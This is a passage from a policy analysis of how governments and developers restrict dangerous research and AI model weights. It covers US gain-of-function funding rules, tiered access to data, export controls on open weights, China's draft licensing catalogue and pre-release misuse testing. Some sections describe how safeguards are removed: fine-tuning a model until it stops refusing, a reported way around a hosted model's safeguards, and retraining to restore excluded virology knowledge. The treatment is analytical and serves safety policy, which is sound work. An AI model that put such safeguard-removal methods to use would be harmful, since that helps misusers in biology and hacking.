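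In 2024 the government combined these policies into one, to take effect on 6 May 2025. Universities would identify risky projects, assess them and agree with their funders on how to reduce the risk, including how to communicate the results. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more harmful, and ordered a replacement policy. *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) noted that universities had already prepared for the 2024 policy, and that by 9 May only the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had issued guidance on the order.

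The replacement took more than a year. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) prohibits federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These include making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct agent. The policy also prohibits funding for research in certain countries or with certain foreign institutions.

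The policy works mainly before and during an experiment:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function research or could become so, and the university certifies the answer.
2. If the agency is considering funding a project that could become dangerous, an independent panel reviews it, normally within 90 days. The scientist must show how the experiments will avoid the prohibited outcomes.
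3. If the work may be producing a prohibited outcome, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the funder within 24 hours.
4. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose current funding and be barred from federal life science money for up to five years.

The panel may also check up to a quarter of the projects that scientists reported as safe. This matters because scientists have a strong incentive to classify their own proposals as safe.

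Control over manuscripts is much looser. Journals "could consider" reviewing papers on potentially dangerous research more strictly. Authors must describe the precautions they took if their journal asks about such research. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's preparedness office, says the policy is "not intended to impede" publication.

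Officials can still consider the risks of information earlier, because the harms they weigh can include an "information hazard", and a scientist may have to accept conditions on sharing results to get funding. Such a condition could conflict with NSDD-189 if it limited the reporting of unclassified fundamental research, and it could remove the results from the EAR's fundamental research exclusion. The 2026 policy leaves the export regulations unchanged, so universities will need to consider both the policy and the regulations when reading any such condition.

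The table shows where each measure acts.

| Measure | Stage at which it acts | Effect on a finished, unclassified paper |
|---|---|---|
| NSDD-189 | Before the grant | Protects the author's freedom to publish, subject to statutes |
| 2024 policy, never fully applied | Funding and experiment | Authors would have followed a communication plan agreed with the funder |
| May 2025 order | Funding, including current projects | No general duty to get permission |
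| July 2026 policy | Funding and experiment | Voluntary extra review by journals, plus any grant conditions |
| Dutch licence | Manuscript | Needs permission if controlled and not basic research |

According to Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), the prohibition covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Both relied on American funding, so a rule like this might have prevented the dispute by preventing the research. It would also have prevented scientists from learning whatever the research had to teach, and Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that infectious disease experts fear the policy will weaken preparation for future outbreaks. This loss is hard to weigh without knowing what the research would have found.

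The main gap is privately funded research. Universities that receive federal life science funds must report risky work paid for by others, but laboratories with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The government accepts that it would need new legislation to stop all such research.

The rules were still incomplete in late November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept projects suspected of falling under it paused until NIH set its own requirements. Agencies had until about 17 November to issue guidance, but a week later Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, showed none from NIH for this policy.

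### Publishing the finding and restricting the data

The July policy does not prohibit research done only on computers unless it involves a restricted foreign party, but it does cover proposals to make a dangerous agent designed on a computer. A White House office will also convene a group to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this monitoring with a ban on funding. Computational work can still produce hazardous files, so some researchers have started to restrict the files.

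The study by Wittmann and colleagues of AI-redesigned toxins and DNA screening, which *Science* published in October 2025, is the clearest example. Anyone can read that the screening software missed many redesigned sequences and that an update caught most of them. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds the sequences and some of the code in tiers according to risk. Researchers who want access must identify themselves and explain their purpose, experts review the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement not to pass the material on. An endowment pays for the service, and material that is no longer sensitive can be released. Microsoft, whose researchers led the study, believes this was the first time a leading journal had endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

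*Science* had no such arrangement in 2012. Part of the difference is that somebody built and paid for the later system before publication. The hazard was also easier to separate from the finding. A screening company needs to know that its software has a weakness and how to fix it, and other readers can understand the problem without the sequences. Fouchier wanted surveillance laboratories to have the particular mutations in his paper, so hiding them would have removed the part he considered useful.

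Tiered access has drawbacks. A researcher in a poor or politically isolated country may have trouble getting approved, and critics cannot check the withheld results without applying to the organisation that holds them. One careless recipient could also release everything. Files shared under a promise of secrecy are not legally "published", so if they contain technology on the Commerce Control List, sending them abroad from the United States could still need a licence.

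*Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI* (2026), a proposal in *Science*, would apply the idea to biological data in general. It recommends "biosecurity data levels", modelled on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Most data would stay open. The strictest levels would cover the small share that could most help an AI model learn what makes a virus spread or evade immunity. Scientists would analyse those data inside secure computer systems.

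Researchers already have to apply for access to some human genetic data that NIH controls to protect patients' privacy, which is a useful precedent for graded access. But graded access would have to keep hostile readers from learning general facts about biology, which privacy rules do not have to do. It would do most for new measurements, because the genomes of many human viruses have been public for years. It would need support from databases in several countries, or authors could deposit their data wherever the rules were loosest.

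### Biological models trained without human viruses

A developer can also leave hazardous data out of a model's training set. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released with open weights in 2025, learned from more than nine trillion letters of DNA and can predict and generate genetic sequences. Brixi and colleagues (2025) report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. In their own tests, the model was poor at predicting how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses.

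Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested whether further training could undo the exclusion. They trained a version of Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect humans, and it improved on viruses it had not seen. It also gained some ability to identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade immunity, though the extra training had not included that virus. It scored 0.6 on this task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The training partly undid the exclusion, but the recovered ability was weak, and predicting a mutation's effect is far from making a virus.

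Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that additional training quickly restored some of the knowledge a model lacked because data had been removed from its training set. Even before that additional training, a simple test could extract some relevant signals from the model. Removing the data therefore does not remove everything a model can infer from related organisms.

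Excluding data from training still seems worthwhile, since an ordinary user gets a less hazardous tool and a misuser has to do extra work. However, researchers with good reasons to study human viruses would have to retrain the model or use another, and once the weights are public, the developer cannot stop anyone from adding the data back. Combining exclusion with graded access to data is stronger than either alone, because a person who downloads the model would also have trouble getting the best data to train it on.

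### Research on AI's own dangerous capabilities

People who test AI models for dangerous abilities face a similar choice about what to publish. Urbina and colleagues (2022) reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that a commercial drug-design model had proposed 40,000 probably toxic molecules in less than six hours, including known nerve agents. They published this warning but not the list of molecules. Critics could reasonably reply that proposing a molecule is much easier than making it, and the paper did not test whether the molecules could be made.

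For language models, evaluators often publish scores and keep the questions private. *Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions within their specialties, and OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, scored 43.8%. Such scores can inform a government or a developer without teaching readers any virology.

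Evaluators have a second reason for secrecy that virologists do not. If the questions get into training data, a model may remember the answers, and the test no longer measures its ability. Even a harmless test can therefore lose its value when published.

When test questions are private, outsiders cannot tell whether they are fair, or whether a high score means that a model could help with a real weapon. Li and colleagues (2024) instead released more than 3,000 questions with *The WMDP Benchmark*, after removing sensitive material. Anyone can run and criticise that test, but its questions mostly measure knowledge that comes before the dangerous steps, so a high score is weaker evidence of danger.

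Describing why a model failed can be sensitive too. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found little evidence that AI models helped novices complete its main tasks. According to a summary by Homeland Security News Wire, the research groups SecureBio and RAND then studied the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Publishing this analysis helps readers interpret the trial, because a more accurate model might help novices more. But the conversations record where novices got stuck, which is a good reason to restrict the full transcripts.

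Evaluators who find a prompt that gets around the safeguards of a model running on a company's servers can tell the company first and publish after it has fixed the problem, when the prompt may be nearly useless. The H5N1 papers were different because nobody can issue a fix for a published virus sequence. Evaluators of hosted models can therefore be more open about methods, provided that they wait for the fix and tell the developers of any other models that share the weakness.

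The government's own tests are the most secret, because the NSA's process for deciding which models the June 2026 order covers is classified. Classification protects the tests, but a developer who disagrees with a result may not be able to see how the NSA reached it.

### Choosing the stage

For research as dangerous as the H5N1 experiments, the funding stage is the best place for binding rules. A scientist who objects to the rules can refuse the money, there are no results yet to recall, and an American funder can set conditions for a laboratory in Rotterdam that is otherwise largely outside American law. The government also avoids most of the First Amendment problems of licensing a paper. Both H5N1 groups had the same funder, which could have reviewed their projects together, whereas withholding only one of the papers would have achieved little.

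The duty to stop and report during an experiment is useful because funding rules cannot handle unexpected results. It also addresses accidents. The H5N1 debate shifted over time from terrorism to the danger that an altered virus might escape from a laboratory, and decisions about manuscripts do not reduce that danger.

By the manuscript stage, several people usually know the result and the author has strong reasons to publish it. Requiring a licence at this stage is hard to justify except for a narrow category of work that authors can recognise. The Dutch case counts against using general export rules, because scientists did not know whether the rules covered their work and the courts never settled the question. Voluntary review works better when reviewers can offer something other than yes or no, such as a funded system for sharing the sensitive part. It will fail if the author refuses to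 cooperate, or if the same few lines are both useful and dangerous.

After full publication, the only response left is to accept the gap in export control, which is also the right response for most biology because the hazard is small. Governments can then focus on controls such as DNA screening. In November 2026, NIH told the researchers it funds to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the new national screening policy, starting no later than July 2027, according to Harvard Medical School. That rule will apply whether a sequence comes from an open journal or a restricted archive.

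## Open-weight AI models

Readers of the H5N1 papers would still have needed a laboratory, a virus and considerable skill to repeat the experiments. People who download an AI model's weights need only a large enough computer, because the weights contain the capability itself. The developer usually cannot find out what they do with the model.

### What a developer gives up

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which first put model weights on the Commerce Control List, explains why weights matter more than the rest of a model. A model's design and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer, but producing an advanced model's weights takes thousands of specialised chips and several months. Someone who downloads the weights skips that stage.

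Most of a developer's safeguards are lost when it publishes a model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, use separate filters to check questions and answers, and close the accounts of suspicious customers. Only the training is built into the weights, and anyone running a private copy can train the model further until it stops refusing, as Lermen and his colleagues did with a Meta model for less than $200.

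A developer can't repair other people's copies of a model once its weights are public. When the US government learned in June 2026 of a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, the company could switch the model off and add safeguards because it ran the model on its own servers. If the weights had been public, anyone with a copy could have kept using the old version.

Some safeguards are harder to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) reports on small language models whose training data had been filtered to remove text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far outperforming safeguards added after training. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The method also suits biology better than hacking. A developer can remove virology papers without spoiling a general assistant, but the ability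 to find flaws in software comes largely from the programming skill that customers want.

### The control that left out published weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS created ECCN 4E091 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry covered the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take almost four months at full speed to reach that threshold, and longer in practice.

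BIS chose training computation as its measure because it is a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and developers set it in advance. BIS said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

Exporters needed a licence to send covered weights to any country. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories were exempt if they met security conditions and did not store the weights in places such as China. BIS would presumptively deny most other applications. It reasoned that a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model, and that nobody could easily stop copies from spreading afterwards.

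The entry did not cover weights that were "published" under section 734.7(a). A developer would therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to an Indian company, but not to post them where anyone in India could download them. The result is the same as for the manufacturing manual in the earlier example, except that BIS foresaw it and wrote it into the control.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave several reasons for leaving published weights alone:

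- It knew of no open-weight model that had reached 10^26 operations.
- The best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less computing power and partly because closed developers had better unpublished methods.
- Small research groups used open models to study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small firms used them for products such as translation tools.
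- Governments and independent researchers could examine open models for risks themselves.

BIS concluded that "for now" the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks, and that the government would keep monitoring them. It did not claim that it lacked the power to control published weights. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains the exclusion differently, arguing that nobody can contain weights once they are public. That is a good reason not to control later copies, but it does not explain why BIS chose not to control the first posting.

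The entry also excluded closed models less capable than the best published model, because a thief would have no reason to steal them. If one company had published an exceptionally strong model, its competitors could therefore have exported weaker closed models without a licence. BIS also let people train published weights further without bringing the result under control, using up to a quarter of the original computation or 2 × 10^25 operations, whichever was higher.

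The rule also covered closed weights that a foreign company had trained on chips subject to the EAR. A Chinese developer that trained a large model on such chips could therefore have come under US jurisdiction if it kept the model private, and could have avoided this by publishing it.

BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and before that date Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026, as part of a rule that also restricted remote access to chips. The repeal removed the controls on both model weights and chips, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

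The Commerce Control List no longer has an entry for the weights of large general-purpose models. Closed weights of US origin are probably still subject to the EAR as unlisted items, so BIS can require a licence for a particular recipient or use.

### Whether a restrictive licence prevents publication

Developers call many models "open" although their licences impose conditions. ECCN 4E091 used the general definition of "published", so whether a large model with an unusual licence was controlled could have depended on how BIS read a few clauses. The entry no longer exists, but the same question would arise under any new control that uses that definition.

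Section 734.7 refers to restrictions on "further dissemination", which most naturally means terms about passing a model on, not terms about using it. Meta's licence for its later Llama models, for example, lets people redistribute the weights if they include the licence. It also forbids a list of harmful uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. None of these terms stops an ordinary user from giving the file to somebody else, so the weights probably count as published.

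Other terms give a different answer:

- **A permissive licence.** Z.ai, a Chinese company, released its GLM-5.2 model under the MIT licence, which lets people copy and redistribute the files freely. These weights are clearly published.
- **Research use only, with no sharing.** The weights are not published, as with Meta's first LLaMA model before it leaked.
- **A form to fill in before downloading.** This resembles a subscription if everyone who fills in the form gets the file. It does not if the developer picks and chooses.
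- **A ban on sharing with certain countries.** As with the click-through agreements described earlier, this may keep the weights subject to the EAR.

A developer that adds such a ban out of caution therefore faces more uncertainty than one that allows everything. BIS could fix this by stating that a clause requiring users to obey export law does not count as a restriction.

Publishing a model's weights does not remove export controls on its other parts. Most open-weight developers keep their training data and training code private. If that code is controlled technology, an American company would still need a licence to send it to some of the foreign engineers who already run the model.

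### The letters of June 2026

The Commerce Department's strongest action against an AI model concerned weights that only Anthropic had. Reddie writes that an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help hackers, and that Amazon's chief executive told officials. On 12 June Commerce sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

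Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach a military-intelligence user in countries such as China or Russia.

The letter went further than ECCN 4E091. It treated a model as controlled technology, whereas the 2025 rule had covered only the weights. It also treated use of the model through Anthropic's service as an export, although the 2025 rule had placed no new limits on such access. This departed from BIS's earlier advice that using software over the internet was not an export if the user did not receive the technology or source code. Finally, the letter used a section aimed at particular countries to impose a licence requirement covering every foreigner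 in the world.

The Commerce Department began easing the controls on 26 June, when it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to listed American organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls on both models (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Neither side explained what Anthropic had changed in Fable 5, so outsiders cannot judge whether the order made the model safer.

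Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, written later that month, described Mythos as still limited to approved US institutions. The licence requirement had ended, but the description could still be accurate because Anthropic was already limiting Mythos to selected partners who would use it to secure important software.

Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5, sued to cancel the order. Its employees in Canada had lost access. Lifting the controls probably weakened the company's case, since courts do not usually rule on an order that no longer binds anyone unless the government seems likely to repeat it. If the suit ends for that reason, the claim that access to a model is an export will remain untested.

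### Would publication have ended the order?

Suppose Anthropic had answered the 12 June letter by posting both models' weights on an open website. Neither Commerce nor a court appears to have addressed this question, so what follows is analysis of the regulations.

Section 744.22(b) applies only to items "subject to the EAR", so on the EAR's text it would have stopped covering the weights once anyone could download them without restrictions, even if a thief had posted them. Anthropic could then have emailed the weights to Canada. It could probably also have resumed its hosted service for foreign customers, at least for the parts it had published, because even if using the service counts as receiving the model, the customers would have been receiving something already public.

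Whether posting the weights would itself have required a licence is a harder question. The letter required a licence for any export to a foreign person, and posting weights sends them to foreigners everywhere. But in its old answer to the scientist with the foreign publisher, BIS said that the EAR do not cover technology made public by the transaction itself. By the same reasoning, Anthropic would not have needed a licence to post the weights.

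The government could have replied that the 2011 answer was about scientific papers, that BIS no longer prints it with the regulations, and that it was never meant for a company that had received a specific written warning. It could also have relied on the statute's section on emerging technologies, since the exclusion for published information is only a regulation and the power Congress granted might be wider. The statutory argument is stronger, but BIS normally uses its statutory powers through the EAR, and the exclusion applies throughout the EAR.

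The text favours Anthropic, but not clearly enough for a careful company to risk the penalties. BIS could also have responded within days by adding weights to section 734.7, as it did with gun files. But the military-intelligence services named in section 744.22 could have downloaded the weights before then.

Anthropic had no reason to try this because it sells access to its models, and publishing would have given them to its competitors. An is-informed letter works well against a company that wants to keep its model private, but it may have no legal force against one that is about to publish its weights. BIS would need a written exception to reliably stop an open release, and that exception would probably face a First Amendment challenge, although it is unsettled whether weights are speech.

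Until then, the government's main tool against such a release is persuasion. In June it persuaded OpenAI to limit a closed model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners, though the company objected that this should not become "the long-term default".

### China's draft catalogue

China may start requiring licences for the release of weights before the United States does. On 16 October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce published Announcement 48, which proposes 40 additions to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. The proposals cover several parts of the AI industry, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The ministry took comments until 15 November.

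Companies would need a licence to export the weights and the main private technology of a large model, such as its source code and training methods, if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- Its developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It has reached a "global leading" level, which the draft explains as a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations.

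The first condition matches the repealed American one and would currently cover no models, since the Chinese models with the most training computation had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The second condition, on the number of parameters, suits China better. Chips are scarce there, and developers often build models with a great many parameters but use only a small part of the network for each task, so a count of operations makes the models look weaker than they are. Four Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had passed two trillion parameters by late October. However, a developer could avoid this condition by building a slightly smaller model.

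The third condition is the vaguest and could cover the most models. The draft mentions overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency and how often people use a model, but does not name a body to do the ranking. A model that ranks tenth in the world on one narrow measure might need a licence.

China's ministry has explained that the restriction does not cover technology that is already public, including published weights. The American rule is similar on this point, but China would probably treat the first posting differently. If the exemption protects only weights that are already public, a developer that posts a new model above a threshold would be exporting controlled technology. The announcement does not settle this, but the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suggests may be aimed at open releases.

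The form is part of an interim system that took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register any export of the 40 technologies in advance, and must also register exports already under way. Registration does not authorize an export, but it gives the ministry a list of who is sending what abroad before it decides which exports to license.

| Measure | What it covers | Weights already public | First posting of weights | Status |
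|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091 | Closed weights trained with 10^26 or more operations | Not covered | No licence | Never enforced; repealed November 2026 |
| US letter of 12 June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access to them | Probably not covered | Probably no licence, but untested | Lifted 30 June 2026 |
| China's draft | Weights and core technology of models over any of three thresholds | Not covered | Probably a licence | Draft, with interim registration in force |

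The exemption also lets a company with a model above a threshold avoid needing a licence by publishing the weights before the catalogue takes effect, so the draft may cause some releases that it was meant to control. Any government that announces a limit on publication in advance has this problem. The interim registration reduces it only if companies treat an open release as an export and register it.

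China would not necessarily refuse the releases that worry American officials. ChinaTalk describes China's controls on frontier models as mainly a way to protect intellectual property. A licensing office with that aim might refuse a harmless model with a valuable design and approve a dangerous one that would win foreign users. Chinese developers have gained trust and customers abroad by publishing their weights, so the government also has a commercial reason to grant many licences.

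### How much time a restriction could buy

A restriction on one developer's weights matters only until somebody else publishes an equally capable model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated the gap at four to seven months for cyber tasks.

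The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found slightly longer gaps for Chinese models. According to the National Law Review, in May it judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, and in July it found GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. Later in July, Kimi K3 ranked first on a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

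These estimates are close enough to be useful, but each depends on the tests behind it. A developer can train a model to do well on a well-known benchmark, and coding scores are weak evidence of ability in biology. Users can also improve an open model after its release with better tools or extra training, so its initial score may understate what people will eventually do with it.

The gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose a closed model can find serious flaws in software, and its developer immediately gives it to the people who maintain that software, who need six months to fix the worst flaws. If an open model with the same ability appears after four months, attackers can use it on unfixed software for two months, rather than the six they would have had if the first model had been open from the start. With a gap of seven months, the worst flaws would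 be fixed in time. The six-month figure is invented, and WannaCry showed that many organisations do not install fixes even when they have them.

The length of this gap depends on the fastest open-weight developer in any country. A US licence requirement would lengthen it only if an American company was about to publish a model stronger than every foreign open model, which does not seem to be the usual situation at present. American testers judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to be "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" when it came out in June. In the earlier formula, q is close to 1 for an American developer whose model is weaker than one already online, so reviewing its release has very little value. Review is much more valuable when a developer is well ahead, because q is lower.

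A sensible licensing rule would therefore cover only weights that are clearly more capable than the best already published. ECCN 4E091 used that comparison to exempt weaker closed models, and BIS could use it to identify the few open releases worth reviewing. BIS would need tests that measure dangerous abilities directly, because a model that writes well can score higher on general benchmarks than one that is better at hacking.

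China's draft could lengthen the gap more than an American rule, because Chinese companies now publish many of the strongest open models. If both countries licensed releases, the gap would depend on developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, which have fewer chips. For both rules to have this effect, the two governments would have to refuse the same kinds of model, and so far they want control for different reasons.

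### Testing for the worst case before release

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can try to find out how dangerous they would be if hostile users had them. This requires trying to modify the model, not just testing it as an ordinary customer would use it, because the unmodified model may refuse questions that a modified copy would answer.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had delayed the release in July for more safety tests, explaining that the company could not pull the weights back once they were out. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how, before the release, OpenAI trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and hacking. For biology, OpenAI gave the model tasks related to creating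 biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, it trained the model on security competitions in which a program has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text.

The modified model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. It was slightly better at biology than existing open models but did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for releasing the weights.

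Trying to train a model for misuse is a much better test than checking whether it refuses harmful requests. OpenAI could train its model with more skill and computing power than most misusers have, so it is reassuring if a serious attempt produces poor results. The test also requires few extra resources relative to the harm it might prevent, since the developer already has the staff and the chips.

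The test has limits that the release makes permanent:

- **It measures current techniques.** People may find better ways to improve the model in two years, when the developer can no longer withdraw it.
- **The comparison can drift.** If every developer asks only whether its model is a little more dangerous than the last open one, a series of small steps can lead to a large increase that nobody approved. Comparing the model with a fixed threshold, as OpenAI also did, avoids this.
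- **The developer marks its own work.** It chooses the tests, the effort and the threshold, and it has usually spent a lot of money on the model by then.

The last limit is the easiest to fix. An outside group could repeat the modification, or at least check the developer's methods, before the release. A government could make this a condition of public contracts without requiring a license to publish. Other companies could still skip the tests, and if only careful developers took them, the fastest open developer would still determine how soon new capabilities become openly available.

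The review set up by the June 2026 executive order apparently leaves out open-weight models, although they need testing before release more than hosted models do. The omission makes sense only if the government expects open models to be too far behind to matter.

### The argument over Chinese open models

The order to Anthropic strengthened the case for openness outside the United States. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" on its models overnight, both the economies that used them and the American companies that sold them would suffer. A hospital or bank that runs downloaded weights on its own computers does not face this risk.

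By mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many models. Alibaba's Qwen models were the base for about 40% of new modified models on Hugging Face. OpenRouter's customers choose models partly on price, so these figures probably overstate the Chinese share of all AI use. But they show that many developers will use a foreign open model when it is cheap and good enough.

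Supporters of American open models argue that restricting them would give the market to Chinese companies without making anyone safer. This is persuasive for models that are no better than the Chinese ones. It does not justify releasing a model that is far ahead, because that would give attackers something they could not get from China.

BIS also cannot use export controls to keep Chinese open models out of the United States, because those controls govern what leaves the country and published weights are not subject to the EAR. MacCarthy therefore proposes to regulate sales instead. The National Law Review warns that American companies can still face export-control problems depending on how they work with a Chinese model. The risk is presumably that they send controlled information to the model's developer, which downloading a public file does not involve.

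Critics of openness have to show that the extra risk from open weights is large, and the evidence has been thin. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that open models should be compared with closed models and with existing tools such as search engines. They found too little research to tell how much risk open models added for most kinds of misuse. That was a fair criticism of claims about the models of the time. It is weaker now because the US government considers some closed models dangerous enough to restrict, and open models with similar scores have tended to follow within months.

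Seger and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that developers can get many of the benefits of openness without open release, for example by giving researchers special access or releasing a model in stages. These alternatives work for safety research, where a laboratory can examine a model under an agreement. They do much less for a company that wants a model no government can switch off. That company needs its own copy of the weights, and a developer that publishes the weights can no longer withdraw them from anyone.
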